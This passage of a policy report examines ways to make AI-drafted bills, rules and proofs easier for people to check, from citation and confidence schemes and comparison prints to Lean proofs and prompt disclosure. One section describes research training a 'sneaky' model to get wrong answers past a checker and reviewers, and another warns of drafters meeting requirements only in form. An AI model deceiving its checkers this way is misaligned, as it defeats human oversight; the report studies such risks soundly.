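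Automatic pauses would be the best rule for challengers with AI, but also the easiest to abuse. The GAO has already warned some protesters about citing decisions that don't exist. Still, such a rule could have halted the NEH cancellations when the first lawsuit was filed on 1 May 2025, the day Kadetsky's grant was due to begin.

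## Making drafts easier to check

How much work a check takes depends partly on what the drafter hands over, and rules can require the drafter to hand over more. The scholars suing over the NEH cancellations needed months of litigation to see the prompt and the answers behind the cancellations. If a rule had required DOGE to publish both on 2 April 2025, a reader could have found the faults that day.

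### Citations and stated confidence

A drafter can cite a source passage for each claim and state how sure she is of the claim. The checker can then go straight to the passages and spend most of her time on the doubtful claims.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated how much review this saves. Ahuja, an independent researcher, ran four AI models on six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting fees from a fund's terms and reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions. Each model worked in three setups. In the first, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a step in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it.

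Ahuja calculated what share of the output a reviewer must inspect, starting with the lowest-confidence items, to leave at most 1% of items wrong. Ahuja used half of the cases to set the confidence cut-off and the other half to test it.

| Setup | Items correct | Share to review | Tests within the error limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
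| The same, plus a self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Ahuja concludes that the setup with the self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup and was the only one to break the error limit. But the setup without the self-check also broke the limit in three tests, so the contrast between the two comes from a single test. The extra time is about 12 seconds of computing, which hardly matters to a lawyer who has a week to review a rule.

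The 100% starting point also exaggerates the saving. A plain tool gives no confidence levels, so Ahuja's reviewer has no basis for choosing which items to skip. But if 3.8% of items are wrong, correcting the errors in a random 74% of them would leave 1% wrong on average. The saving over random checking is therefore closer to a third than a half.

No human reviewers took part, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer catches every error she looks at. But the experiments with planted errors described earlier found that careful readers miss many. In the setup with citations and confidence, the confidence scores ranked a correct item above a wrong one only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Across the setups, the figure for summaries of real fund filings was 52%. That task is probably the closest to summarising the evidence for a rule, and most of the other documents were synthetic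 and tidier than real ones.

Citations are more dependable because software can confirm that quoted passages exist. In the middle setup, about 93% of them did. A person still has to decide whether each passage supports the claim.

### Showing what a bill changes

Many US bills consist largely of instructions for editing older laws. As Representative Tom Graves told Roll Call (2019), one "strike this" line could remove 100 pages of current law without the reader knowing what they contain. A comparison document shows the old law with the bill's deletions crossed out and its additions marked.

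House committees already had to include such comparisons in their reports. Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* describes a newer rule that called for a searchable electronic version for every bill by the end of 2017. The software that produces these comparisons, the Comparative Print Suite, became available throughout the House in October 2022, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2024).

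The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) describes a 14-page bill with 48 changes to five laws. It also quotes a committee lawyer who had spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand and then watched the program do it in ten seconds. That is one person's account, but a large time saving is plausible because the work is mechanical.

When the program can't carry out an instruction, it flags it for a person to investigate. The bill may contain a typing error or a wrong citation, or the stored copy of the law may be out of date. This is useful for checking AI drafts, which reportedly can contain wrong statutory references. The Next Web quotes Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House drafting office, as saying of the tool, "There's no hallucinations." The Clerk has claimed "a high degree of accuracy", according to Data Coalition's *What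 is Version Control?*, but doesn't seem to have published an error rate.

A comparison of the bill with existing law would have shown the 120-day limit on interim US attorneys crossed out in 2006, so readers wouldn't have needed to look up the old statute. It would have helped less with the 2017 tax act, where the error was a category missing from a list.

The Clerk's office warns that free-standing provisions, which don't amend any existing law, matter as much as amendments. A drafter who knows that staff rely on comparisons could put a new power in a free-standing clause that applies "notwithstanding any other law". The comparison would show no change to the laws that the clause overrides.

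Access is another limit. By July 2026, more than 400 House staff could use the tool that shows changes to existing law, and just over 70 staff in Senate offices had access through a pilot, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). All the users it lists work for Congress, so a reporter or a small advocacy group would have to find another way to compare a bill with existing law.

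### Laws that a computer can test

A comparison shows a law's new wording but not its effect in each case. Some researchers therefore rewrite laws as computer programs. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets lawyers and programmers write the code for each article beside its text and structure that code as a general rule with exceptions. Its developers found a bug in the official software for French family benefits when they wrote the rules for those benefits in Catala.

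In the invented bill with a £10 million spending limit, a computer could quickly test all the million or so scenarios and list any in which the minister may spend without approval. That would make it easy to check the sponsor's claim that there are none. But a programmer would first have to decide whether the power to "modify the application of this Act" covers the spending limit. If she decided that it doesn't, the computer would report that the bill is safe, even if she was wrong.

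AI can produce such translations quickly, but somebody has to check them. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, tested this on the EU's data protection law. An AI drafter invented a situation ending in a yes-or-no legal question and wrote the relevant rule and facts in code. Four AI checkers scored each result for realism, structure, logic and law, and the drafter revised it until the average score passed 70 out of 100. Four hundred samples passed, and people picked 120 of the clearest and sorted them into good and bad. A legal expert then reviewed their verdicts.

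Some samples that passed the AI checkers were wrong. In one, a manufacturer hired a health provider to examine its machine operators, then asked for their anxiety scores and medication records for its own personnel department. EU law lets health professionals process such data for occupational medicine. The AI-written rule applied this exception to the whole programme instead of to each organisation separately, so it allowed the employer to use the data too.

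That rule was logically consistent and ran without errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that automated checks couldn't reliably catch such mistakes. The translations worked best for rights that depend on a short list of conditions, such as the right to move one's data to another service. They worked worst for absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people break by doing nothing.

Automated checks can miss a mistake in the reference they rely on, however many are run. One of the answer keys in Ahuja's study was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers. Every automated check still passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only because a result looked implausible.

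A legislature could avoid the translation by enacting the program itself. Its members would then have to review code, which few of them can read.

### Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians have a more developed version of this method. They can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

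OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

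Lean catches slips such as sign errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about serious errors in the majority that have no Lean proof. People have to read those, which the writing can make hard. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

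A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written version is right. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that its model found the solution in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code doesn't faithfully match the written version, which in one place claims more than the code proves.

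According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the team that found the mismatch, thinks the code contains a solution different from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers can therefore have some confidence in the theorem while studying a faulty explanation of it.

Even a perfect translation would help legislators less than it helps mathematicians. A theorem may take three lines to state and 1,000 pages to prove. Once a computer has checked the proof, a person needs to read only the statement and its definitions. Almost every clause in a statute has legal force, so a person would still need to read almost all of it.

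### Training models to write for weaker checkers

AI developers can also train a model to explain its work so that others can follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to reach right answers could make its written solutions harder for people to check.

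Their alternative uses a small model as the checker and two copies of a stronger model as writers, one "helpful" and one "sneaky". Both earn a reward when the checker accepts their solutions, but the helpful writer's must be correct and the sneaky writer's must be wrong. The researchers then retrain the checker on both writers' solutions and repeat the process. As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at judging the helpful writer's solutions.

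The helpful writer solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers, but it can still be the better choice if reviewers catch a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 5% of its drafts and reviewers miss 40% of them, so 2% of all drafts go through with an undetected mistake. If a clearer model makes mistakes in 8% of its drafts but reviewers miss only 15% of them, that share falls to 1.2%.

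People also became worse at spotting the sneaky writer's mistakes, so the method produces a model that is good at deceiving them. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in areas such as deciding whether a regulation is lawful.

### Limiting how much AI text arrives

Clearer drafts are little help if reviewers don't have time to read them. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that an agency should limit its use of language models to what its human reviewers can handle. He also wants senior staff to do an extra review when a model's mistake could change the substance of a rule.

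The invented office from the start of this report had 250 review hours a year and needed 15 hours to review each AI draft. It could accept 13 drafts a year if it kept its load at 80% to avoid long waits. At the 12 minutes that DOGE allowed for each proposal, it could accept 1,000. An agency head who wants speed can therefore stay within the 80% limit by shortening reviews, unless a rule also sets a minimum review time.

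Ascher presents his principles as good practice that courts wouldn't enforce. The software company described earlier shows what can happen without a limit, but there seems to be no published example of an agency adopting one. An agency's internal limit also doesn't bind the lobbyists and commenters who send it text.

### Reading periods

U.S. House rules normally require a bill to be published 72 hours before the vote, though a majority can waive this. New York's constitution requires three days unless the governor declares that a bill can't wait. Governor Andrew Cuomo did so in January 2013 for a gun control bill, which passed both chambers in about a day. The bill set a new limit on ammunition magazines but omitted an exemption for police officers.

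The hidden provisions discussed earlier show that extra reading time has limits. The conference report containing the clause on US attorneys was published in December 2005, almost three months before the final vote. House members had about three days to read the provision giving senators a right to sue, and they knew about it when they voted. In San Francisco, by contrast, a two-week delay led supervisors to restore several reporting requirements, because they could still amend the text. These few cases suggest that a reading period helps most when readers can still change the text. No study appears to have measured whether bills with longer reading periods contain fewer hidden provisions.

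A fixed reading period also makes long bills harder to check. Seventy-two hours of nonstop reading allows 72 minutes a page for a 60-page bill, but only about three for a 1,400-page bill. AI makes extra pages easy to write, so a reading period that grew with a bill's length would suit AI drafting better.

### Single-subject rules

Most US state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, but Congress has no such rule. Splitting a 200-clause bill into ten bills of 20 clauses cuts the total number of clause pairs within the same bill from 19,900 to 1,900. Clauses in different bills can still interact, especially if both bills amend the same law. More importantly, splitting a bill lets members vote against one measure without losing the others, which House members couldn't do when the senators' right to sue came before them.

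How well a single-subject rule works depends on whether courts enforce it. Minnesota has one, yet its legislature passed a bill of about 1,400 pages in the last minutes of its 2024 session. More than a year later, a county judge struck down the law's ban on a type of gun trigger for breaking the rule but left the rest in force.

The word "subject" is also vague, which gives judges a lot of discretion. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen studied how state judges applied the rule to citizens' ballot measures, and found that where courts enforced it aggressively, judges' votes tended to follow their presumed political views. A legislature that can't predict what a court will count as one subject may ignore the rule, or leave out harmless provisions to be safe.

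### Disclosing prompts

Ascher recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output also see the prompts that produced it. A reviewer who sees "justify option B" learns that nobody asked the model to compare B with anything else. She can also ask the model a neutral question and see whether the answer changes. The NEH lawsuit is the best evidence that prompts can reveal how an official made a decision.

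Voluntary disclosure is hard to get. An advisory group of mathematicians urged AI companies to publish the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for its 722 manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One congressional staff member told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it because it still feels taboo.

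An official could also get around the rule by working out the answer she wants in a private chat, then disclosing a second, neutral conversation that leads to it. Disclosing every attempt would reveal more than disclosing only the final prompt. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones it failed to solve. An agency that ran ten cost analyses could likewise be required to publish all ten, which would expose the bias from choosing the best one.

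### Making the drafter prove the case

The strongest of these measures lets a checker reject whatever the drafter hasn't shown to be sound. OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without this safeguard. In August 2026 it released ten results with proofs formalised in Lean, and wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that "we take responsibility for their correctness". It described the 722 manuscripts it released in October as raw research data and acknowledged that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, leaving readers to find them.

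Federal approval for voting rules, described earlier, shows that this burden can work for a large number of texts. Covered states and counties had to show that a new rule wouldn't discriminate. In her dissent from the 2013 decision, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 changes between 1982 and 2006. Officials altered or withdrew more than 800 others after the department asked for more information. These numbers don't show how many discriminatory rules got through, or whether the department blocked some harmless ones.

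The burden also delays lawful measures while their drafters assemble the proof, and it lets opponents of change keep asking for more. Sunset clauses impose a similar burden later, when drafters have results to show.

### Drafters who satisfy only the form

A drafter can meet each of these requirements in form and still leave out what a reviewer needs to know. The clause that let senators sue had an accurate heading about notifying the Senate, but the heading didn't mention money. An agency can cite a real passage for every sentence and leave out the study that contradicts them all. Ascher warns that review could become a formality, with officials approving whatever the model produced. The checklist experiments described earlier suggest that training a model to meet such requirements could make the problem worse.

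The objection is weaker for requirements that a checker can test with a sample. Suppose a drafter says that 95% of her 1,000 citations support their claims. A checker reads 40 at random and rejects the draft if six or more don't. If the drafter's figure is right, the draft has about a 1% chance of being rejected. If only 80% of the citations support their claims, the chance is about 84%. Overstating the figure is therefore risky, provided that the drafter loses something when a draft is rejected.

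But a sample will usually miss a single harmful clause, so checkers can't rely on sampling to enforce honest headings, single-subject titles or a promise that nothing is hidden.
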